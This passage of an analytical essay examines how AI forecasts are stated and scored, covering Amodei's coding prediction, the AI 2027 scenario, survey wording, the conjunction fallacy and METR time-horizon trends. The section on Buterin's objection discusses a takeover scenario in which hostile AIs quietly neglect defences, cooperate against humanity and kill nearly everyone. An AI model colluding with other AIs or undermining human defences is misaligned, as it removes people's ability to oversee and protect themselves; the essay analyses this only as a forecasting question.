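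The twelve-month half of the prediction can't be scored, because "may" fits a 5% chance as well as an 80% one. Nothing that happened by March 2026 could have proved Amodei wrong. He did give a number earlier in the same conversation, when he put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent" that AI models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is reasonable for a forecast about a decade, but it is several times longer than the period he had allowed for the 90%.

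Employment figures can't be used to test the claim, although many people heard it as a forecast of mass layoffs and some treated the survival of programmers' jobs as proof that it had failed. Amodei had said from the start that programmers would still have work, and he later said that a company whose AI writes 90% of its code needs just as many engineers, or possibly more. Greenblatt guessed that engineers at such a company would be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of little value. The share of code written by AI is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of the effects on jobs and productivity that most people wanted to know about.

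### The most likely year and the median year

The date in a claim can mislead even when it is perfectly clear, if readers take the most likely year for the median. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone these chances of arriving:

| Period | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 15% | 20% |
| 2028 | 13% | 33% |
| 2029 | 11% | 44% |
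| 2030 | 9% | 53% |
| Later, or never | 47% | 100% |

Here the mode is 2027 and the median is 2030. The median is later because the distribution is lopsided. The milestone can come decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it. A critic who declares the forecast wrong on 1 January 2028 because the milestone hasn't arrived would be citing an outcome to which the forecaster gave an 80% chance.

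A forecaster's median can also move later without any change of mind. If 2027 ends and the milestone hasn't arrived, the forecaster has to drop the expired 20% and rescale the remaining 80% to total 100%. The chance of arrival by the end of 2030 is then (13 + 11 + 9) / 80, or about 41%, so the median is now after 2030 and the mode is 2028. A journalist could fairly report that the expert had pushed back the date, even though the expert had learned only that the milestone didn't arrive by the end of 2027.

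Kokotajlo and colleagues described their medians as "somewhat longer" than 2027 in a note they added to the AI 2027 website in November 2025. That phrase covered both Kokotajlo's median for AGI, 2028, and Lifland's, 2031. Lifland was a little less precise when he told Filan that everyone on the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely. The note corrects the impression that the team was confident about 2027, but printing the two medians next to the title would have corrected it better and seven months sooner.

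Two months after the note, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. A Guardian story, which the Irish Examiner also ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, began by saying that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". His team complained in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the Guardian and others had compared the old mode with a new median, which makes any delay look longer. Some reports also mistook the default chart on the team's website for Kokotajlo's view, though it used Lifland's settings. The chart wasn't strictly Lifland's median either, because it showed what the model produces with every input at its middle value, which can differ a good deal from the middle result of many simulated runs.

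The journalists were still right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to January 2035. The team also admitted that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so a reporter in a hurry was unlikely to make a like-for-like comparison. By April 2026, the AI Futures Project had moved both men's medians about a year and a half earlier.

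Readers can easily make all these mistakes with a claim that gives a single year. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should state a wide spread of dates instead. His main reason is that well-informed experts have disagreed for years, and a forecaster with a narrow range has to assume nearly all the others are wrong. The forecaster in the table above could say "a one in five chance by the end of 2027, and about an even chance by the end of 2030", which is short and hard to misquote.

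A scenario can't do this, because a story has to put each event on some date. Always choosing the likeliest event also causes a problem, which Lifland described to Filan. If there is a 3% chance of a shock each month, a writer who always picks the most likely outcome for the month will produce a story with no shocks. But the chance of at least one shock in the thirty months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027 is 1 − 0.97³⁰, or about 60%. The team therefore included some events that were individually unlikely, and Lifland thinks they probably should have included more. A story with no surprises would have been less realistic, even though critics are right that each of these events is improbable.

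### A share of votes reported as a chance

Careful researchers can lose track of a question's wording too. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, runs a regular survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). An early round described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In November 2025 the institute announced that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress a 28% chance.

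The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened, not what the probability of each scenario was. A predicted share of votes differs from a probability. For example, a pollster can be 90% sure that a candidate will win with 55% of the vote.

Some invented numbers show the size of the gap. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 20% chance. He or she expects 90% of the panel to vote "rapid" if it happens, and 10% to do so, mistakenly, if it doesn't. The share of votes to expect is then

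0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 10% = 26%

On the same assumptions, an expert who answers 23% gives rapid progress only about a 16% chance. The answer is sure to equal that probability only if the expert expects the whole panel to agree and be right.

Critics pointed this out within weeks, and by 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected its report. According to the corrected text, the average expert predicted that 23% of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. This describes the question accurately, but may still misstate what respondents meant by their answers. One superforecaster on the panel admitted answering the simpler question by mistake, and others probably did the same, since the scenarios took up three and a half pages and nothing at the end reminded people what they were predicting.

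The odd design makes sense because the institute wants to score its panelists in 2030, and no official table will show whether progress was "rapid". A vote by the panel settles that instead. The design becomes a problem when someone reports the result without mentioning the vote.

The first report also left out the words "best match". Panelists had only three scenarios to choose from, and even the slow one is ambitious. In it, AI can do roughly half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person about eight hours. A panelist who expected less than that still had to vote "slow", so the 28% includes both people who expected the slow scenario and people who expected even less progress.

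A better survey would ask each panelist two questions, one about their own probability and one about the panel's vote. Researchers could report the stated probabilities and score the answers about the vote. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026), researchers running the LEAP round of April and May 2026 asked for timelines for a "rapid AI progress" scenario.

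### When the criteria are too narrow

Strict rules can go wrong in the opposite way, by letting a claim pass or fail on a technicality. The one hit on AI Forecast Ledger's list was a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The cutoff for gold that year was 35 points, and Google DeepMind's model scored exactly 35. If it had scored one point fewer, it would have been just as good at mathematics, but the ledger's success rate would have been zero out of five instead of one out of five.

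The count of code at Anthropic has a similar weakness. The lines that the company doesn't credit to Claude include some that other software generated automatically. Suppose, using invented figures, that out of every 100 merged lines Claude wrote 82, other software generated 10, and people typed 8. Claude's share of all the lines is 82%, which is a miss. If the automatically generated lines are excluded, its share is 82 out of 90, or 91%, which is a hit. Greenblatt tried to settle such matters with a definition that excludes practice code from the training of AI models, artificial data and probably scripts that nobody merges, but includes work that employees might otherwise have done. The definition is sensible, but people could still disagree about how to apply each part of it.

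A precise rule can also test the wrong thing. For example, AI Forecast Ledger judged Hinton's prediction about reading scans by the number of radiologists. Two AI models reached the same verdict without seeing the ledger's, but their agreement shows only that the ledger applied its rule correctly.

One protection is to record whether a claim passed and, if it missed, by how much and in which direction. A reader learns more about Amodei's judgement from "about half of merged lines a month after the deadline, and over 80% eight months after it" than from "missed". Another is to decide beforehand which details matter. Doing without safety drivers was the only difficult part of Musk's robotaxi promise, but a lenient judge might call their presence a technicality.

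## How detail and internal consistency affect a scenario's probability

AI 2027 contains dozens of dated claims, and after making each one checkable, a reader still has to judge how likely they are to come true together. Under the conjunction rule, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Every future in which China steals an AI model in February and a White House committee votes on AI in October is also a future in which China steals the model, so adding the vote to the story can only lower its probability or leave it unchanged.

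For a longer story, the chances multiply:

P(A₁ and A₂ and ... and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × ... × P(Aₙ | A₁ and ... and Aₙ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". The second factor is the chance of the second step if the first has happened, and the last factor is the chance of the last step if all the others have. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the whole story has a chance of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 80% per step, the chance is about 11%. A ten-step story is more likely than not only if its steps average better than about 93%, and few people can justify that much confidence in predictions about AI two years ahead.

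### Why people find longer stories more convincing

People often judge the longer story to be the more likely one, a mistake known as the conjunction fallacy. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described many versions of it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In the most famous, students read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. The great majority thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Marcus cites the Linda experiment in his attack on AI 2027, but another of the experiments is much more similar to that scenario.

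In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations sometime in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that this suspension would also happen. Both groups used a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The average estimate (a geometric mean, which suits very small numbers) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Participants thus gave the more detailed scenario more than three times the probability of the simpler one.

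Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. Some people in the first group may not have thought of Poland. If so, the second group learned something useful from the longer version, and the first group's estimate was too low. AI 2027 can legitimately change a reader's mind in the same way, by showing a route to disaster they hadn't considered. But that reader should then raise their estimate for disaster by any route, and keep it above their estimate for the route in the story.

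Whether an added detail makes a scenario seem more likely depends on whether it supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second answer was chosen by 58% of them, but by only 29% when the man over 55 was a different, unrelated man. A cause also seems to have a larger effect when people wouldn't have thought of it themselves. The Istanbul forecasters gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, and gave the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36% chance. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that this gap was smaller than the one for Poland because anyone imagining the fall would think of high prices anyway.

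Tversky and Kahneman's explanation for why people overestimate the probability of a cause and effect together is that people naturally ask how likely the effect is once the cause has happened. The answer is often high, and it raises their estimate for the pair. Readers of AI 2027 could make this mistake at every stage, since each Agent model exists because the previous one helped to build it. Tversky and Kahneman allowed that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they warned that relying on them to judge probabilities "can be highly misleading". In *Conjunction Fallacy*, Yudkowsky applied this to technology forecasts by asking readers about their favourite futurist, "How many details do they tack onto their amazing, futuristic predictions?"

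Students made fewer mistakes when asked to count cases. When the researchers asked what percentage of men in the survey fitted each description, 65% gave the narrower group the higher figure, but only 25% did so when asked how many of 100 men fitted each. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer later argued that such errors can be "made to disappear" by asking about frequencies. Collins reviews the dispute in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. "Disappear" is too strong, since a quarter of the students still got it wrong, but the method is easy to use. A reader of AI 2027 can imagine 1,000 possible futures and ask in how many China has stolen the model by February 2027, and then in how many of those the rest of the story follows.

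### How multiplying can go wrong

Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass, from the early free-for-all to the endgame at the convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to 1.6%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the chance implied by prediction markets was about 75%.

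Yudkowsky named this the multiple-stage fallacy. He thought Silver had probably judged the late stages while picturing the Trump of August 2015 rather than one who had already won four times. People find it hard to change their minds enough about a surprise they are only imagining. People who multiply stages also tend to overlook alternative routes. Trump won enough delegates to avoid a convention fight, so he never needed the sixth stage. And because people tend to give cautious, middling probabilities, a critic can make anything look nearly impossible by dividing it into enough stages.

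Yudkowsky advised against multiplying the probabilities of stages at all, which goes too far, because the formula is always correct and errors come from the numbers people put into it. One of his two examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that his numbers did assume the earlier stages had gone well, and that he had left out other routes to success because he thought them much less likely. He wanted to see more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied stages "all the time". Yudkowsky also picked his Trump example after Trump had started winning, so it can't show how often the method fails.

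The problem with Marcus's multiplication of eight 5% chances is that he treated the conditions as independent "for simplicity". Independence would mean that a company that had just built an AI better than any human at research would be no more likely than before to build an even better one.

A smaller example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Take three of the scenario's milestones for 2027: a model that never stops learning by January, a new form of machine memory by March, and an AI that does AI research better than any human by September. Suppose there is a 25% chance that these problems are easier than most people think, in which case each milestone has an 80% chance of arriving on time. Otherwise each has a 10% chance. Taken by itself, every milestone then has a chance of

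0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%

But each success makes it more likely that the problems really are easy, so the chances rise along the way:

| Milestone | Chance taken by itself | Chance given the earlier milestones |
|---|---|---|
| Model that never stops learning, by January 2027 | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| New form of machine memory, by March 2027 | 27.5% | 61% |
| AI that does AI research better than any human, by September 2027 | 27.5% | 77% |
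| All three (product of the column) | 2.1% | 12.9% |

The correct probability for the whole scenario is 12.9%. A sceptic who multiplies the first column gets 2.1%, about six times too low. A reader absorbed in the story makes the error that Tversky and Kahneman described. Having accepted the first two milestones, the reader finds the third, the superhuman researcher, quite likely at 77% and becomes just as confident in the whole story.

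Proponents who appeal to this link between the steps also have to accept that missing an early step makes later ones less likely. If January passes without the first milestone, the chance of the third arriving on time falls from 27.5% to about 15%. Even if the later milestone doesn't strictly need the earlier one, a miss is evidence that the problems are hard.

One step in a scenario can also make another less likely. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander describes effects in both directions when he discusses the gap between inventing AGI and putting it to use. A sufficiently capable AI could do the technical work of installing itself in a company, which makes fast adoption more likely. But he also considers regulation a very strong argument for a longer gap, and governments have more reason to regulate an AI that alarms them.

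### Similar futures

The table also shows that the superhuman researcher has a 27.5% chance of arriving by September 2027, more than twice the chance of the full story, because it can arrive without some of the story's other details, such as the new form of memory. Defenders of scenario forecasts argue more generally that a scenario is one example from a group of similar futures, and that the group as a whole can be fairly likely even though no single story in it is.

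Max Harms, who wrote the essay on MIRI's website, went through AI 2027 section by section and disagreed with much of it. He expects several companies to stay nearly level, whereas the scenario has one clear leader. He doubts that China will steal the model by February 2027, thinks September is too early for Agent-4, and considers it fairly likely that China will at least have blockaded Taiwan by August. Yet he still thinks the most likely future is one in which humans lose control of the Earth, mostly in 2028. Harms started from much the same view of AI as the authors, so his agreement adds little independent support. But his version shows that the outcome can stay the same even when many details change.

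Defenders of a scenario need to limit which outcomes count as close to it, or they can excuse any failure. A supporter could still say that events were broadly following the scenario even if the predicted theft never happened, the leading company had close rivals and the dates slipped by fifteen years. A fair defender would say in advance which features matter, such as AI taking over most AI research before 2030, and accept that the forecast has failed if they don't occur.

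It also matters whether the story belongs to the most probable group of similar stories. Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast in August 2026 that AI 2027 was the team's "best guess at each moment" of the most likely continuation. This method doesn't necessarily produce the most likely single story, although Harms assumes it does. Suppose there is a 60% chance that governments leave AI companies alone, after which one of ten very different things happens, all equally likely. There is a 40% chance that governments clamp down, which leads to the same long delay nine times out of ten. A writer who always takes the more likely step ends up with a story that has a 6% chance and misses the story about the delay, which has a 36% chance.

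Harms is right that the method resembles the planning fallacy, the habit of estimating how long a project will take by imagining each stage going normally. He also predicts that people will look back on AI 2027 and think its timeline was too fast.

### What scenario planners mean by "plausible"

Companies and governments used scenarios long before anyone wrote one about superintelligence, and many of them deliberately avoid giving probabilities. The oil company Shell avoided them in the 1970s and 1980s because probabilities require a complete list of possible outcomes, and its planners didn't believe anyone could write one for the distant future. *Using Scenario Planning to Reshape Strategy*, by Ramírez, Churchhouse and colleagues, similarly advises organisations to develop several plausible scenarios and get better at coping with uncertainty, rather than try to predict the future.

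In this tradition, a scenario can be plausible even if it is improbable. Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, distinguish plausibility from probability, consistency and desirability. They call a scenario sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", and illustrate this with scenarios for Phoenix, Arizona. A scenario with a 1% chance of happening can meet that standard, and so can several scenarios that exclude each other.

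Derbyshire's *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* draws on the work of the economist G. L. S. Shackle, who proposed rating an event by how surprised a person would be if it happened. In his system, a sequence of events is only as surprising as its most surprising step, so a story made of ten unsurprising steps is also unsurprising. But if each step has an 80% chance of happening given the earlier ones, the whole story has only about an 11% chance. A reader can therefore find every step of a scenario reasonable and still be wrong to expect the ending.

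Some people in the field don't want to separate plausibility from probability. Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue that some of the field's long-accepted distinctions have been unproductive and that loosening them could lead to new kinds of scenario. They describe their proposals as tentative. Some established methods also require probabilities. Cross-impact analysis, for example, estimates how each event would change the probability of the others.

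Planners have good reason to care about plausible events that probably won't happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, and recommends treating AGI forecasts the same way. A government could reasonably use AI 2027 to test its plans, even if it thought the dates were much too early. But a 1% chance might justify a contingency plan and still be far too low to justify abandoning other priorities, so someone eventually has to estimate the probability.

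Kokotajlo and his colleagues can't rely on plausibility alone, because they offered AI 2027 as a forecast. They have since moved somewhat closer to the planners' practice of writing several scenarios. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the team wants its scenarios to use different years because it is unsure of the timing. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, which recommends a delay, superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, which Kokotajlo considers a little late.

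### Vitalik Buterin's objection

Readers can also rule out a scenario without estimating its probability if its parts contradict each other. Kokotajlo recommends a version of this test for policies, which he calls "scenario scrutiny". The planner writes out, year by year, what carrying out a plan would involve. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many plans fail this test.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, questioned the internal consistency of the scenario's darker ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). Leaving aside whether the timeline was too fast, he objected that the leading AI becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are. The scenario's graphic shows cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, along with mind uploading, yet in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with engineered diseases that have spread unnoticed. Buterin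 found it hard to believe that a world with such medicine would be so helpless against infection.

He worked out what better defences might achieve, starting with technology that people are already developing. Cleaner indoor air might cut transmission fourfold, tests that alert people as soon as they are infected might cut it threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system might cut it 1.5-fold. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5), which he thought was enough to stop even measles from spreading. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters and sensors in buildings. The defences wouldn't have to be perfect, since a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

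Kokotajlo replied a day later, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), that he didn't "see the contradiction." He imagined the leading AI companies absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors during 2028. The new medicine would exist, but nearly all the AIs developing it would share the same hostile aims and could quietly neglect whatever might stop them. There would be no second-strongest AI on humanity's side. On the 80,000 Hours podcast that October, he described a future in which a handful of companies each run a few AI models in a million copies, so that about ten minds decide almost everything.

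This answer removes the contradiction by adding a condition. Kokotajlo admitted that, as far as he remembered, the scenario hadn't specified it "one way or another". By the conjunction rule, an added condition can lower a scenario's probability but not raise it. The condition is also open to doubt, since Harms expects no company to have a clear lead. Kokotajlo said he would feel more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other, but he still thought it unlikely that any of them would have a trustworthy AI, because making one takes time and they would all be racing.

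Tom Davidson, another researcher in the discussion, thought that even a six-month lag might be fine, because a takeover and building large physical defences would both take years. He added that company staff who didn't want to die could ask human experts for the best defensive ideas and become suspicious if their AI had missed them. Lukas Finnveden answered that several hostile AIs might cooperate against humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of these AIs wouldn't betray the others to the humans for a reward. They didn't settle the matter, but they narrowed it to whether anyone else would have a capable and loyal AI in time.

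Kokotajlo also conceded that real events would probably be much less "clean" than the scenario, perhaps more like a messy war, and said the scenario was so clean because of pressure to keep the text short and simple. Buterin's criticism therefore weakens the case for the specific 2030 ending more than it weakens the general warning, and it barely affects the dates for 2027.

Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a rival scenario of a few pages running to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would struggle to explain who builds the defensive tools, because nobody would be able to build them before 2028, and by then the hostile AIs might be working to undermine the builders. The request was fair, because Buterin's more hopeful future also requires several things to be true at once. His defences depend on local authorities that the leading AI doesn't control, computer systems that it can't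 immediately hack, and a public that it hasn't talked out of defending itself.

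## Extending a measured trend to a date

A scenario can be internally consistent and still put its events in the wrong years. Forecasters usually support their dates by extrapolating a trend. They choose a measurable quantity that has grown steadily, decide what level it must reach before a milestone arrives, and calculate when it will get there. For coding milestones, they most often use the time horizon, which the Berkeley nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025.

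### What METR measures

An AI's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, has a 50% horizon of about four minutes, so it succeeds about half the time on software tasks that take a professional four minutes. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the AI works. On tasks they complete, AI agents are typically several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

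METR's researchers start with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with written instructions and a program that checks the result. They pay professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and take the geometric mean of the successful times. They then run each AI about six times on every task, look for cheating, and fit a curve to the results:

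log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the AI's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. A more capable AI has a higher α, and β sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which p is 80%. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

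Forecasters of automated coding tend to prefer the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, because a company can't rely on a programmer who fails half the time. METR (2026) warns in a note on the method's limits that the two horizons aren't fully independent, since both come from the same two-parameter curve. If an AI improves only on very long tasks, the fitted curve gets flatter, and its 80% horizon can fall.

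Horizons have grown quickly. In February 2026 METR estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours at 50% success. According to Todd, the 80% horizon reached three hours in April. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the test had too few hard tasks left. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the next version of the test, which included much longer tasks, in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. It found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish work that takes a person about a week and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, according to Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which took both figures from The Information.

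The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that should take eight hours or more. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

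Nguyen and Fithian also found that the time a task takes a person is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as easy for AI as those that take 30, so extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and the models of early 2025 may therefore have required less real improvement than the chart suggests. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so this problem doesn't apply to the more recent growth.

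### Calculating the date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time until it reaches a required level is

t = d × log₂(H* / H₀)

where d is the doubling time, H₀ the present horizon and H* the required one. The logarithm counts how many doublings are needed. Suppose that automating a software engineer's job requires an 80% horizon of one work-year, about 2,000 hours. Starting from three hours in April 2026, the horizon has to grow 667-fold, which takes 9.4 doublings. At four months per doubling that is about 38 months, or June 2029. At seven months it is about 66 months, or October 2031.

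Nobody knows whether one work-year is the right requirement. For the original AI 2027 model, Lifland set the requirement at ten years, and Nikola Jurkovic, the model's other main forecaster, set it at a month and a half. The table shows the formula's results for several requirements, all starting from three hours in April 2026.

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings | Arrival at 4 months per doubling | Arrival at 7 months per doubling |
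|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 work-months (250 hours) | 6.4 | June 2028 | January 2030 |
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | June 2029 | October 2031 |
| 3 work-years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | December 2029 | September 2032 |
| 10 work-years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | July 2030 | September 2033 |

Lifland's requirement was 80 times Jurkovic's, but at the faster rate this delays the predicted date by only about two years. Errors in the present horizon matter even less. If the true horizon in April was 2.3 times shorter than three hours, the predicted date would be about five months later. An error in the doubling time matters more because it applies to every doubling.

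The doubling time depends on which years a forecaster includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023, and 89 days for models released since 2024. METR calls the first figure seven months, although it is nearer six and a half. In the one-work-year example, the three rates give April 2031, August 2029 and July 2028.

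The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older set of 170 tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days since 2023, and the newer set of 228 gave 131 days for mostly the same models. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR considers the new set better and thinks it probably represents a slightly different range of difficulty. The old figure was within the new one's margin of error, or very close to it, but switching from the old set to the new would have made a forecaster's one-work-year date more than ten months earlier.

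The AI Futures Project made that switch in April 2026, added newly tested models, and changed two of Kokotajlo's inputs. He cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need from three years to one. Starting from three hours, the simple formula gives 60 months to AC with the old inputs and 38 with the new ones. The faster doubling accounts for about 16 months of the difference, and the lower requirement, which removes 1.6 doublings, accounts for the other six or so. His median for AC moved by about a year and a half, because the full model contains much more than this formula. Lifland, who now used a doubling time of 4.5 months, moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030.

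The two changes have different kinds of support. METR's data justified the shorter doubling time, or at least were consistent with it. Kokotajlo lowered the requirement because of "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6", which is a judgement about how close a current model seems to the goal. That may be a sound reason, since people who use a model learn things a test can't measure. But it means a date can move by half a year without any new data.

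### Titotal's critique of the AI 2027 model

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. AI 2027's authors thought that doublings might get shorter, which would make the growth faster than exponential, or "superexponential". Their original timelines model gave roughly 40% of its weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 4 and the third about 3.6. The total time for n doublings is then

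4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months

As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 45 months. On this curve, the horizon doubles infinitely many times in less than four years, so it becomes infinite.

Titotal, a computational physicist, worked through the model's code in June 2025 and pointed out that the date when the horizon becomes infinite doesn't depend on the starting horizon. On this curve, an AI that could only do nanosecond-long tasks would pass a horizon of a trillion years before the end of 2029. For 2030, the equation gives a negative number with an imaginary part. When a Reddit user started the full simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely date for superhuman coding was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

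A curve that eventually breaks down can still be a fair approximation for a year or two, as titotal accepted, but using one requires good reasons, and the published ones were weak. One was that an AI may need fewer new skills to go from one-month to two-month tasks than from one-day to two-day tasks. Titotal doubted this because there are far more tutorials and examples for short jobs than for long ones. Another was that AI better than any human should have an infinite horizon, but the forecasters weren't sure that METR's definition allowed one. A third was that companies now release models sooner after finishing them, but titotal showed that this implies slower growth, not faster. If a company held an old model back for seven months and a new one for only one, it finished them six months further apart than their release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove this argument.

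The model's "exponential" option also got faster over time, because the code added a speed-up from AI helping with research. Titotal ran that part of the code backwards and found it implied that AI progress was already about 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate of the speed-up was 3 to 30%.

The team's second method, which it preferred, began by fitting a curve to scores on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research tasks, to predict when AI would match the best humans. Titotal found that the code never used this curve and instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Lifland replied that the curve had "informed" those dates. Titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised because a table in the write-up did list the dates, but maintained that the write-up gave readers the wrong impression.

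A graph on the AI 2027 website probably misled more people than any of the equations. It showed METR's data with a steep line continuing upwards, and Alexander and Kokotajlo both shared versions of it as the scenario's prediction. No version of the model had produced the line. The caption said each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the model used 10%. The last data point, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was at 30 minutes instead of 15. The graph also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the line seem to fit better. Lifland then plotted real runs of the simulation that reached superhuman coding in March 2027, and agreed that the graph didn't represent them.

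Meanwhile, readers had started to grade the forecast by its plotted line. In the comments on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), someone compared GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes with the four hours that the line showed for the end of 2025, and called the result strong evidence against the superexponential model. The commenter was right that no model would get near four hours that year. At a four-month doubling time, the three-hour horizon of April 2026 would reach four hours by about June, so the line was roughly half a year too early. It is fair to fault the line for this, but the model itself gave a wide range of dates.

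Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for the mistakes and promised to fix most of them. They maintained that superhuman coding by 2027 was a serious possibility and that their forecast was the best available, and challenged others to do better. They first replied that the criticisms wouldn't significantly move their overall median, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that they plausibly might. A revised model, already on the website when titotal published, put Lifland's own dates about two years later and treated the 10% figure as uncertain.

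Titotal declined to offer a rival forecast but drew six curves that arguably fitted the data. Depending on the curve, superhuman coding would arrive anywhere from within a year to never. There were only 11 data points, too few to distinguish between the curves.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 15-minute horizon in February 2025, and 14 months later the record had reached three hours, which is 3.6 doublings at about 3.9 months each. METR's seven-month trend would have given only one hour. A constant 4.5-month doubling would have given about 2 hours 10 minutes, and the superexponential curve, without the extra speed-up from AI research, almost three hours. The recent doubling time turned out to be a better guide than the long-run trend, which Titotal had thought forecasters should estimate instead. The curve's shape is still unresolved, because the gap between 2 hours 10 minutes and three hours is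 well within the measurement error.

The shape of the trend greatly affects later dates. At a constant four months per doubling, the one-work-year horizon arrives 38 months after April 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, it arrives after 25 months, and the ten-year horizon arrives only four months later.

### Uplift and revenue as alternatives

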